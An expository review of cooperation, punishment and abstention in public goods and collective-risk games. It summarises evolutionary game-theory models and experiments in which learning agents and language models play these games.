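# Cooperation, punishment and abstention among AI agents in repeated games

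## The games, the choices, and what it means for a group to settle

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by holding back, but all of them lose if everyone does. Economists have studied how people play such games in the laboratory for more than half a century, and biologists have used the same games to model evolution. More recently, researchers have had AI agents play them, including programs that learn from rewards and large language models that read the rules as text and answer with a move. Part of the interest is practical, because such agents increasingly act for people in decisions that affect a shared outcome. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives budget allocation, shared computing capacity and negotiation over common resources as examples. Agents that meet repeatedly may come to cooperate, free-ride on one another's contributions, punish,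 or stay out of the game. Researchers disagree about which of these to expect, and sometimes about what it means for a group to have settled on one.

### The public goods game

Most of the experiments use the public goods game. Each of n players decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and splits it equally among all n players, including those who gave nothing. If player i contributes aᵢ, the payoff for the round, in the form used by Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, is

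payoff of i = (r / n) × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) − aᵢ

The multiplier must be between 1 and n. At 1 or below, the group gains nothing from contributions. Above n, each unit contributed would return more than one unit to the player who gave it, so there would be no dilemma.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses five players with one unit each and a multiplier of 3. Each unit put in the pot becomes three and is split equally, so every player gets 0.6. The giver therefore loses 0.4, while the other four gain 2.4 between them. Each player nets 2 if all five contribute and 0 if nobody does. A lone free-rider among four contributors nets 2.4, and each contributor nets 1.4.

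| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Free-riding (taking a share while giving little or nothing) earns 0.4 more in every row. In game theory, a dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the others do.

Experiments differ in their payoffs and in whether players carry wealth between rounds. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens per round to keep or invest. Each invested token paid 0.4 to every member, a multiplier of 1.6, and each member earned 20 rather than 0 when nobody invested. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let ten language-model agents carry their wealth from one round to the next, with a multiplier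 of 3. Under full contribution everyone's wealth triples each round, so 10 tokens would grow to 590,490 after ten rounds. Because the stakes rise, the later rounds are hard to compare with those of a game that starts afresh each round.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. A public goods game with two players and a multiplier of 1.5 is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 0.5 if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, the free-rider earns 0.75 and the giver loses 0.25.

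### Punishing and staying out

Many experiments add a second stage in which players see who contributed and may pay a fee to reduce another player's earnings. In the five-player example, let the fee and the loss both be 1. If one contributor punishes the lone free-rider, the free-rider's earnings fall from 2.4 to 1.4, less than the 2 that contributing would have brought. The punisher's earnings fall from 1.4 to 0.4, while the other three contributors keep their 1.4. Economists call leaving the punishment to others second-order free-riding. The basic rules also let a free-rider pay to reduce a contributor's earnings, which is called antisocial punishment.

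Fehr and Gächter used a steeper scheme. Each punishment point took 10 per cent off the target's earnings for the round, and the punisher's fee rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. In their game, a lone free-rider earns 44 tokens and each of the three contributors earns 24. If each contributor pays 2 tokens to assign two points, the free-rider's earnings fall to 17.6 tokens, below the 32 that each player earns when everyone contributes fully.

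The other added choice is abstention, in which a player declines to take part and collects a fixed outside payoff. García and Traulsen describe the usual assumption that this payoff is higher than what each player gets when nobody contributes and lower than what each gets when everyone does. In the example, that range is between 0 and 2, and they set the payoff at 1. With this ordering, a population's choices can cycle. If at least two players remain, they play on without the abstainer. In the two-player version that Song and Han (2025) analyse in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, one player's exit ends the game for both. A contributor who declines to punish is still taking part, so they are not an abstainer.

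### What repetition changes, and what a known last round does

In a single round, a player does best by free-riding. In a repeated game, players can base their moves on what happened in earlier rounds, which can give the others a reason to keep contributing. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Suppose all five players follow the rule "contribute as long as everybody has contributed so far, otherwise never again", which game theorists call a grim trigger. Keeping to the rule gives each player an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). Breaking it gives 2.4 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the rule is therefore at least as good whenever δ is one sixth or more, which is a low threshold.

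The prisoner's dilemma works the same way. García and Traulsen use the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With δ = 0.9, a player facing tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) expects 30 from steady cooperation and 13 from steady defection.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, withdrawing contributions in a group hurts fellow contributors along with the culprit, and the punishment stage is attractive partly because players can target it. The second weakness is more serious. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely, because never contributing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the other four never give, a player who gives alone loses 0.4 every round. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) reports that the indefinitely repeated game has uncountably many equilibria.

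In theory, a known last round undoes even that. Suppose everybody knows that the game lasts ten rounds. No rounds follow round ten, so every player who cares only about payoff keeps the unit. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so they keep the unit in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. This is called backward induction. Fehr and Gächter point out that a punishment stage does not prevent it, because no selfish player would pay a fee to punish in round ten, so the threat is empty.

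Backward induction assumes that each player is rational, knows that the others are, and knows that they know it. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a 1982 result in which a small doubt about this is enough to make cooperation rational in a finite game, if the game is long enough. It is also unclear what a player should conclude if an opponent cooperates in round one, since backward induction rules that out.

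People only partly follow the prediction. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve public goods experiments without punishment. Average contributions began at 40 to 60 per cent of the endowment, but 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round. In Fehr and Gächter's own experiment, 82.5 per cent of subjects in fixed groups with a punishment stage gave everything in the final round, when the theory predicts they would give nothing. In the two-player game, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) that the payoffs and the length of the game affect how much people cooperate at the start, which would not happen if players reasoned backwards from the end.

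Language models vary more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models over ten rounds. Some defected at the end, while others mostly kept cooperating even in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. The models that kept cooperating might treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, or they might simply not reason backwards from the end. The study's design could not distinguish between these explanations.

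Which prediction applies therefore depends on what the agents know about the game's length. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) scored models against backward induction for a 15-round game, but the prompts never said how long the game would last. The corrected version withdrew the comparison. Cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15, which had looked like a departure from equilibrium, are compatible with an equilibrium in a game of unknown length.

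### Four meanings of "settled"

A one-round equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. In the five-player game, the equilibrium is for all five players to free-ride. We can work this out from the payoff table without playing any rounds.

An equilibrium of a repeated game is a set of complete plans, such as five grim triggers, from which no player gains by switching plans alone. A repeated game can have many equilibria. According to García and Traulsen, static concepts in evolutionary game theory show which states are stable once a population reaches them, but not how it would reach them.

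An absorbing state is one that a changing process cannot leave once it has entered. It need not be an equilibrium of either kind. For example, if everyone in a population contributes unconditionally and players change strategy only by copying one another, with no random variation, everyone will keep contributing whatever the payoffs. A free-rider would do better, but none will appear because there is no free-rider to copy.

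An end state is the pattern of play in the last rounds of a run, which is one group's complete history. It is the only one of the four that an experimenter observes directly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) measures the change from the first round to the last and counts it as movement only if the median run shifts by more than 0.10 on the outcome's scale. Of the eleven models with complete public goods data, seven finished with higher contributions than they started with, three finished exactly where they began, and one declined. These results contrast with the decline in human groups, but they don't show whether contributions from the seven would still have been higher in round 50.

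Hu and colleagues' experiment shows how much the senses of "settle" can differ. They told some groups that the game would last exactly ten rounds and others that it would go on indefinitely. The equilibrium predictions for the two conditions differ, but the experiment recorded only ten rounds in each.

### Three kinds of AI group

The first kind consists of language models that the experimenter prompts anew each round. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran three agents for ten announced rounds. Every prompt contained the rules, worked payoff examples, the round number and all three agents' previous moves, and a program then read "contribute" or "keep" from the reply. Their models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large), which mostly converged on keeping, are now old, but the procedure is still typical. The model stays the same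 during play while its prompt gets longer. Settling can therefore mean only that the moves stop varying as the history lengthens, and they could still change in the next round. A model that gives the same amount from start to finish has not settled in any interesting sense, because its behaviour never changed. Huynh, Pham and colleagues call nearly flat contributions across different levels of risk a default, a term that refers only to behaviour and not to the model's reasoning.

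Reinforcement learners do change. In Q-learning, the commonest method in this literature, an agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), estimates of how much reward will follow from action a in situation s. After each round it updates the entry for what it just did:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience displaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the old value of free-riding and the best value in the next situation are both 1. A learner that free-rides on four contributors receives 2.4 and raises the value of free-riding to 1.23. The learner usually picks the action with the highest value, but with a small probability it picks at random to explore. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also studies actor–critic learners,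 which store a policy for choosing actions separately from the estimates used to improve it.

Such agents have settled when their values or policy no longer change enough to alter the preferred action. They still make occasional random moves as long as they explore, so play can vary even under a stable policy. Settling is harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning because the other players are learning too, which shifts each agent's best response. Zheng and colleagues report that, with the payoffs held fixed, two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma reach high cooperation when they retain past experience and weigh the future heavily.

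In the third kind of group, strategies spread through a population because other players copy them or selection favours them. In the standard model, the Moran process, each step selects one individual, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and replaces a random member with a copy of it. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had language models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions, then let the three types compete through this process until one remained. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does the same with newer models. Huynh, Pham and colleagues measured what five deployed models earned in mixed groups and simulated the copying from those payoffs. Under their rule, an agent switches to another's strategy with a probability of 50 per cent if the two earn the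 same, and about 73 per cent if the other earns one unit more.

A group settles when one strategy takes over the whole population, which is called fixation. Without mutation, fixation is an absorbing state because a lost strategy cannot return. With rare mutation, the population keeps moving between nearly uniform states, and researchers report the share of time it spends in each. In an example from García and Traulsen, unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players by drift, since the two earn the same until a defector appears and invades. A population can therefore have a high long-run share of cooperation and still collapse repeatedly. Fixation of a strategy also doesn't determine what its players do in a given round, since tit-for-tat players will defect against a defector even after taking over the population.

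There are three competing explanations in the research for where groups of AI agents settle. The first is that the game's payoffs, time horizon, and options to punish or leave determine the outcome, so changing these rules should change where the group settles. The second is that each model has a fixed habit of play, so replacing the model should change the outcome more than changing the payoffs would. The third is that stronger reasoning and harder optimisation push agents towards free-riding, so more capable groups should cooperate less unless something counteracts this.

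## The view that the rules of the game decide where groups settle

Evolutionary game theorists explain where a group settles mainly by the moves available to its members and the payoff of each move, and hardly at all by the members' character. In their models, strategies spread because players copy whoever gets a higher payoff. If a rule change moves a population from universal free-riding to contributing most of the time, the rules must be the cause, because the players are the same as before. The best evidence of this kind comes from adding the options of staying out and punishing to the public goods game.

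### How abstention brings contributors back

*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) models a large population of contributors, free-riders and abstainers. From time to time, N players are picked at random and offered a public goods game. Abstainers decline and collect a fixed payoff, σ. The remaining S players play the game, but if only one player remains, that player also collects σ. Players can't remember earlier rounds or tell who free-rode, so they can't use grim triggers or tit-for-tat.

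This example keeps the numbers from the five-player game (a multiplier r of 3, N = 5 and σ = 1), but the group size S now varies. Each unit contributed returns r/S to the giver, so contributing it changes the giver's earnings by r/S − 1. The giver loses 0.4 in a group of five and 0.25 in a group of four, breaks even in a group of three, and gains 0.5 in a group of two.

Suppose everyone contributes at first, in groups of five. A free-rider earns more than the contributors, so others copy the free-rider and contributions dwindle. Once nearly everyone free-rides, players earn about 0 while an abstainer earns 1, so players start copying the abstainers. Soon most people abstain, and the few who still play do so mostly in pairs. Two contributors earn 2 each, and two free-riders earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the free-rider earns 1.5 and the contributor 0.5. If the two types are equally common,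 contributors average 1.25 and free-riders 0.75. Contributors now earn more than abstainers as well, so they spread and groups grow back to five, where free-riders again earn more than contributors.

Free-riders earn more than contributors in every mixed group, yet they can still earn less on average, an example of Simpson's paradox. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and a multiplier of 5. In the first group, eight contributors earn 3 each and two free-riders earn 4 each. In the second, two contributors earn nothing and eight free-riders earn 1 each. Across both groups, contributors average 2.4 and free-riders 1.6, because most contributors are in the group where most people contribute.

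Their payoff formulas give the size of the advantage for any share z of abstainers:

contributors' average − free-riders' average = (r/N) × (1 + z + z² + … + zᴺ⁻¹) − 1 − (r − 1) × zᴺ⁻¹

The first two terms average r/S − 1 over the group sizes a participant can expect, and the last removes the cases in which nobody else takes part. With r = 3 and N = 5, the difference is −0.4 when nobody abstains. It reaches zero when about 46 per cent abstain, and at 80 per cent contributors are ahead by 0.20. The ratio of contributors to free-riders doesn't affect the difference. When the difference is zero, a participant can expect a group of roughly three. This fits the rule of thumb in EvoLudo's tutorial on the model, *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, that contributing does better than free-riding once the typical group is smaller than the multiplier.

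With a multiplier above 2, the cycle repeats indefinitely and all three types persist. At 2 or below, the population mostly abstains, with brief bursts of contribution. If players switch to whichever strategy is currently best instead of copying others, the population settles on a stable mix of the three. On a grid where players meet only their neighbours, contributors survive at any multiplier above σ + 1, which is 2 in this example. If players on the grid cannot abstain, contributors need a multiplier of about 3.9 to survive.

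Abstention alone does not raise earnings, however. Every strategy earns exactly σ on average over the cycle, which is what players would earn without the game. On the grid, they earn less than σ when the multiplier is low. Abstention prevents permanent free-riding, but the gains from contributing disappear each time free-riders return.

### Adding punishers

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, added players who contribute and then fine every free-rider in the group, paying 0.3 units to impose each 1-unit fine. A free-rider among four punishers receives 2.4 from the pot, pays four fines and ends with −1.6, while each punisher earns 1.1. Free-riding is therefore unprofitable once punishers are common.

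It is hard for punishers to become common. A lone punisher among four free-riders pays 1 into the pot and 1.2 in fees, gets 0.6 back, and ends with −1.6. Each free-rider ends with −0.4. Nobody will copy the punisher, so in a compulsory game a free-riding population keeps free-riding.

A lone punisher among abstainers has no partners and nobody to punish, so it earns 1 like everyone else. If chance copying produces a second punisher, the two earn 2 each whenever they meet. Punishers can therefore spread through a population of abstainers, and abstainers readily displace free-riders. In a comment in *Science*, Boyd and Matthew (2007) called this account the first cogent answer to how punishment becomes established.

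### From single takeovers to long-run shares

To say how much time a population spends in each condition, we need the probability that one newcomer's strategy takes over everybody else. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, write the calculation out. In each step one player considers copying another:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[−s × (the other's payoff − own payoff)])

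The parameter s sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At s = 0 players copy at random, and s = 1 gives the 50 and 73 per cent switching rates in the previous section.

Now put one mutant, a player with a new strategy, into a population of M. The number of mutants rises or falls by one at a time until it reaches M or 0. Let qₘ be the chance of losing a mutant relative to the chance of gaining one when there are m of them, which under this rule equals exp(−s × the mutants' payoff lead). The fixation probability is then

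ρ = 1 / (1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + … + q₁q₂…qₘ₋₁), where the last product runs up to m = M

If both strategies always earn the same, every q is 1 and ρ is 1/M, or 0.01 in a population of 100. Biologists call such a takeover neutral drift. With s = 1, a constant lead of 0.4 raises ρ to about 0.33, and a constant deficit of 0.4 makes it effectively zero.

The final step assumes that mutants are so rare that each either takes over or dies out before the next appears. The population then jumps between four uniform states: all contributors, all free-riders, all abstainers or all punishers. The next mutant is equally likely to belong to any of the three other types, so the chance of a particular jump is one third of the matching ρ. These chances define a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. We can use the chain to calculate the share of time the population spends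 in each state.

Hauert and colleagues calculated these takeover probabilities for 100 players, using a version of the Moran process in which payoffs have a milder effect. A single free-rider takes over a population of contributors with probability 0.08, and a single abstainer takes over a population of free-riders with probability 0.25. A single contributor takes over a population of abstainers with probability 0.07, as does a single punisher. Contributors and punishers earn the same when there are no free-riders, so they replace one another only by drift, with probability 0.01.

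Punishers do so well because they take longer to displace than free riders. On average, 12 mutants appear in a free-riding population before abstainers take over, while 300 appear in a punishing population before contributors who don't punish take over. The table shows the share of time the population spends in each condition.

| Rules | Contributors | Free-riders | Abstainers | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
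| Punishment, no abstention | 0% | 100% | – | 0% |
| Abstention, no punishment | 39% | 13% | 48% | – |
| Both | 14% | 5% | 9% | 72% |
| Both, and punishers also fine abstainers | 24% | 8% | 28% | 40% |

When players can both punish and abstain, contributors and punishers together hold the population 86 per cent of the time. Without the right to abstain, that share falls to nothing, even though abstainers held the population only 9 per cent of the time. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* also stresses that abstainers are essential despite their small share. These figures do not depend on the starting population. They assume that mutations are rare, but in simulations the approximation held up to a mutation rate of about one in M.

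### Leaving the punishing to others

The obvious objection is that second-order free-riders save the fee, so copying should eliminate punishment.

Hauert and colleagues answer that, in their model, punishers and plain contributors seldom meet while free-riders are around. When the two types are alone together, there is nobody to punish, so they earn the same and plain contributors can replace punishers only by drift. Free-riders do invade when that happens, but the population can recover through abstention. Letting punishers also fine contributors who failed to punish made little difference, because punishers can't detect such a failure unless a free-rider is present. This answer depends heavily on mutants being rare. If free-riders keep appearing while punishers and plain contributors coexist, punishers steadily lose payoff by punishing them.

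More frequent mutation can also help punishers. In the compulsory game, they did well only when mutation was frequent, because new free-riders kept punishment in use and so stopped plain contributors from undermining it.

In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025), free-riders play a similar protective role. Players meet in pairs and decide whether to help each other. Punishers pass on help they have received, otherwise help only partners in good standing, and fine those in bad standing. Players who help everybody lose their good standing when they help a free-rider, so punishers fine them too. Without free-riders, punishers could not tell these players from other punishers. Punishers and free-riders can coexist stably, and when fines are cheap and effective enough, average earnings are higher than without punishment.

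The same model also weakens the claim that the rules determine the outcome. It has two stable results, the mixture and universal free-riding, and which one it reaches depends on the starting population. In models of this sort, the rules limit the possible outcomes to a few, and the group's history determines which one occurs.

A common fund is another way to deal with second-order free-riding. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff outperforms previous pool and peer punishment* describes a version in which punishers pay a fixed sum in advance, and each free-rider's fine rises with the number of people who paid. Because payment is made in advance, the fund can identify and fine people who haven't paid, even when nobody free-rides. Song and colleagues say that such cost-sharing largely solves the problem, citing work that includes a 2010 paper by Karl Sigmund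 and others. However, subscribers to a fund pay in every round, even when everyone cooperates and individual punishers would pay nothing. Unless the fund also fines non-subscribers, they earn more than subscribers in every round, so selection reduces the share of subscribers much faster than drift would.

An authority outside the game avoids the problem, since no player can out-compete it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) added one to a prisoner's dilemma whose players could also punish or reward each other. Fining defectors directly was the only institutional punishment that worked consistently. When the authority fined players who punished or rewarded others, cooperation fell. Punishment between players raised cooperation most, but rewards were better for total earnings, because punishing lowers the earnings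 of both players.

### Who may punish whom

Hauert and colleagues allowed only contributors to punish, and only free-riders to be punished. If free-riders can punish too, and players copy those who do better, free-riders have a reason to punish contributors. A free-rider who gives up 0.3 to reduce a contributor's payoff by 1 ends up 0.7 further ahead of that contributor, and so is more likely to be copied.

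Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, allowed every possible punishing strategy in the optional game. Punishment no longer raised cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment over a wide range of conditions. People in their experiments behaved in ways consistent with the model. They concluded that punishment is mostly a way to protect oneself against competitors.

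García and Traulsen trace the disagreement to an assumption about abstainers. In the full set of 24 strategies, a player contributes, free-rides or abstains, and separately chooses whether to punish each of the three types. Cooperation collapses in this set. If abstainers can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain. Contributors and free-riders can still punish either type, but under strong selection these nine strategies produce as much cooperation as the original four.

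The last row of the table suggests part of the reason. When punishers also fine abstainers, a punisher arriving in an abstaining population has to pay to fine everyone. The punisher's chance of taking over drops from 0.07 to 0.005, and punishers' share of time drops from 72 to 40 per cent. Contribution restarts from abstaining populations, so fining abstainers does unusual damage.

Defenders of the rules-based view can fairly reply that who may punish whom is itself a rule. But a modeller must then know every move players could make, including moves nobody wanted, before predicting anything. Even then, the result may not last. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, found that coordinated punishment can emerge when all strategies are available, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits its stability.

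### When leaving affects those who stay

In all these models, abstainers have no effect on the pot. Song and colleagues instead let each abstainer change what the participants share by an amount σ₂, which can be positive or negative. It is positive when, for example, someone moves to private health care and shortens the public queue, and negative when an expert quits a knowledge-sharing group.

With a multiplier of 3 and an outside payoff of 1, punishers dominate the population 86 per cent of the time when abstainers have no effect on the pot, and 88 per cent when each abstainer adds 1 to it. When each abstainer removes 1, punishers dominate only 13 per cent of the time and abstainers 85 per cent. For example, two contributors in a sample with three abstainers would normally earn 2 each. If the abstainers take 3 from the pot of 6, the contributors earn 0.5 each, which is less than they would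 get by staying out. Small groups therefore no longer bring contributors back, as they do when abstainers leave the pot alone.

A helpful effect can be even worse. If the outside payoff is lowered to 0.5 and each abstainer adds 1, free-riders take over completely because they can collect what the abstainers add. For example, two free-riders alongside three abstainers share 3 units and earn 1.5 each without contributing anything. Averaged over all mixtures of the two types in a sample of five, abstaining beats free-riding only if the outside payoff exceeds about 0.6 times σ₂. Below that, abstainers can't displace free-riders and the cycle stops.

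Song and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of conditions at random. Free-riding took over in the vast majority of those where abstaining had a negative payoff, regardless of how abstainers affected the pot.

Song and Han found another way for exit to fail, in a two-player game where players could promise beforehand, at a small cost, to cooperate. Being allowed to leave made players more willing to promise, but most then left, and cooperation fell almost to zero. Rewarding players who both promised and cooperated restored cooperation. Extending the reward to those who promised and then left was less reliable, because some players promised only to collect the reward.

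The rules still determine the outcome in these results, but the results show that it is much harder to predict from a short description of the rules. A moderate change in an easily overlooked payoff can shift the outcome from 86 per cent punishers to universal free-riding.

### What follows for AI agents

If the view is right, changing the rules should affect how AI groups behave much more than changing the agents. Adding punishment to a compulsory game should do little lasting good. Letting agents abstain but not punish should make behavior cycle and keep average earnings close to the outside payoff. Allowing both should produce high contributions with little actual punishing, provided that abstainers can neither punish nor be punished. García and Traulsen expect mechanisms that align individual and group incentives through payoffs to work regardless of how agents learn. They make this claim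 about groups whose members all learn the same way, and they treat dealing with unfamiliar types of agents as a separate problem.

Reinforcement learners come closest to meeting the assumptions. They don't copy one another, but rewards change what they do, and in the 2002 model contributors can also persist when players respond directly to payoffs. It is much less clear that the theory covers language models prompted anew each round. Nothing in such a game makes a model adopt the top earner's strategy. It may detect from the history that free-riders are ahead and still play as before.

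Rare mutation is an equally doubtful assumption. The chain model assumes that one player tries something new while everyone else keeps the same strategy. When all the players are copies of the same model, a reworded prompt or a new version can change them all at once. Punishers then need not spread gradually from one to two to many, and a group could jump straight to any condition, including ones that selection would almost never reach. Sampling can also make each copy's play vary from round to round, which resembles frequent mutation more than rare mutation.

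The games also differ. In these models, strangers meet once in random groups, and a strategy can't depend on who else is present. Most experiments with language models are closer to the repeated game of the previous section, which has many equilibria. The time scales are also far apart, because the 86 per cent is an average over a long series of takeovers, while no takeovers occur in a ten-round run with a fixed language model.

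The theory fits best at the level where people choose which agents to deploy. If companies replace agents that earn little with ones that earn more, they supply the payoff-driven copying that the theory assumes, and simulations that spread deployed models according to their earnings represent this process. Which agents spread then depends on what the companies measure. Selecting on each agent's own earnings recreates the dilemma, while selecting on the whole group's earnings favours agents that contribute. Within a single run, the rules can affect a prompted model only through its response to the text describing them, so a model that contributes the same amount at every multiplier will not follow the cycle.

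## The view that each model brings a fixed habit of play

The rival to the rules-based view is that each language model forms a habit of play in training and follows it under almost any rules. Adding punishment or exit would then matter only for models that habitually use them.

We can tell a habit from a sensible response only in situations where contributing makes no sense. The public goods game doesn't provide them, because a player who contributes at a loss may care about the others. For *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh and colleagues therefore used the collective-risk game, which was introduced to study group decisions about climate change.

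### When contributing pays in the collective-risk game

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what everybody gave. The target is 120 units, so an equal share is 20 per player, or 2 per round. If the pool reaches the target, players keep whatever they haven't contributed. If it falls short, one lottery for the whole group destroys everyone's savings with probability p. The expected payoff of a player who has contributed x units is therefore

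40 − x, if the pool reaches 120

(1 − p) × (40 − x), if it does not

For any p below 1, an equilibrium takes one of two forms. In one, nobody contributes. In the other, the pool ends at exactly 120 and no player has contributed more than 40p. If the pool falls short, anyone who contributed would have done better by giving nothing. If it overshoots, somebody could have kept 2 more units and the group would still have reached the target. If it lands on 120, a player who gives nothing instead expects (1 − p) × 40, so contributing x is worthwhile only if x is at most 40p. Six players who each give at most 40p can reach 120 only when p is at least one half.

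The same threshold determines which choice is best for the group. At a risk of 10 per cent, players expect 36 units each if nobody contributes and 20 if they all contribute their share. At 90 per cent, they expect 4 if nobody contributes and still 20 if they all do. Huynh and colleagues' benchmark is therefore to give nothing when the risk is below one half and 20 units when it is above. It isn't a prediction of what each player will do, since giving nothing remains an equilibrium even at high risk.

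At zero risk, the lottery never destroys the players' savings, whether or not the group reaches the target. A player who contributes x ends with 40 − x whatever the others do, so every contribution is dominated, meaning it always leaves the player worse off. It doesn't help the others either, so neither fear of the lottery nor concern for the group can justify it. The same is true of contributions made once the pool already holds 120 or can no longer reach it.

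### Nearly the same contribution at every risk

Huynh and colleagues tested one production model from each of five developers in 3,950 games. In 550 of these, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk, with ten games per model at each level. The table gives the average contribution per player at three of those levels, and results from all eleven. The last column compares players' expected payoffs with the best a group could have achieved.

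| Model | Zero risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching the target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

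Excluding zero risk, every model except Grok changed its average contribution by at most 0.2 units between risks below 50 per cent and risks of 50 per cent or more, whereas the benchmark rises by 20 units. Replacing Qwen with Grok at 90 per cent risk raises the average contribution by about 20 units and changes the outcome from near-certain failure to certain success. In the original experiment, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

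The models also failed in different ways. Qwen's players gave 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then 95 per cent of them gave nothing in the last. Their groups typically held 108 units before that round and would have reached the 120-unit target in every game if each player had repeated its previous move. Grok's groups passed the target around the seventh round, but each player then gave another 13 units on average.

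Steady contributions at low but positive risk are weaker evidence of a habit than they seem, because a sufficiently cautious player would also choose 20 units for certain over a 90 per cent chance of 40. That choice requires a score of at least 0.85 on the standard measure of relative risk aversion, where a risk-neutral player scores 0. But caution cannot explain why four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at any other risk level.

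In 150 further games, Huynh and colleagues questioned one player in separate calls so that the answers could not affect the game. All five models stated the rules correctly every time. One question was whether giving 2 every round and reaching the target pays more on average than giving nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly in all 90 cases, Gemini in 99 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 84 per cent, and their answers changed with the risk as they should. At 10 per cent risk, they mostly answered that giving nothing pays more, but the players who gave that answer still contributed about 20 units.

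This gap fits well with a fixed habit of play, but the question left out the hardest part of the decision because it specified whether the group would reach the target, which a player in the game has to guess. A cautious player could also answer correctly about the average and still prefer the certain 20.

### Habits that respond to partners

Games among copies of one model don't show how it treats partners who play differently, so Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners that follow a fixed rule. If the partners always give 0, the group can never reach the target, and if they always give 4, it reaches the target without the model's help. In both cases a player who knew the partners' rule would give nothing, but no model did so in any of the 500 games.

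The models did not know that their partners followed scripts, so some early contributions were reasonable. Contributions made after the outcome was settled are more informative. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at that stage, and Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing. Qwen wasted 12.1 units per game on groups that could no longer succeed and 8.1 on groups that already had. Grok wasted 11.1 and 16.2, respectively. The prompt showed every past contribution but not the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain part of this waste.

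For every model except Grok, the kind of partner accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions. Risk, alone or in combination with the kind of partner, accounted for at most 5 per cent. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would have accounted for half of the variation. Grok's contributions depended mostly on its own opening move. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games and then usually kept giving 4.

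Luna and Qwen have fixed habits in the sense that they react to other players in settled ways, but the amounts they contribute can vary a good deal. Luna gave 20 units beside partners who always gave 2, but only 4.5 beside partners who always gave 4. Qwen gave 18 beside partners who always gave 2 and about 30 beside partners who gave nothing. Their reaction to the stakes, however, hardly changes.

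A model's record with its own copies is a poor guide to its results in mixed groups, particularly when falling 2 units short of a threshold means total failure. When the pool held 108 units before the last round, Qwen's players gave nothing in 92 per cent of cases and Gemini's in 0.1 per cent. Gemini always reached the target when playing with its own copies, but five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Five Claude players and one Qwen player reached it in all 30, because Claude tends to give slightly more than its share. One Grok player was enough for a group with five Qwen players to reach it in 25 of 30 games.

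### Which habit spreads

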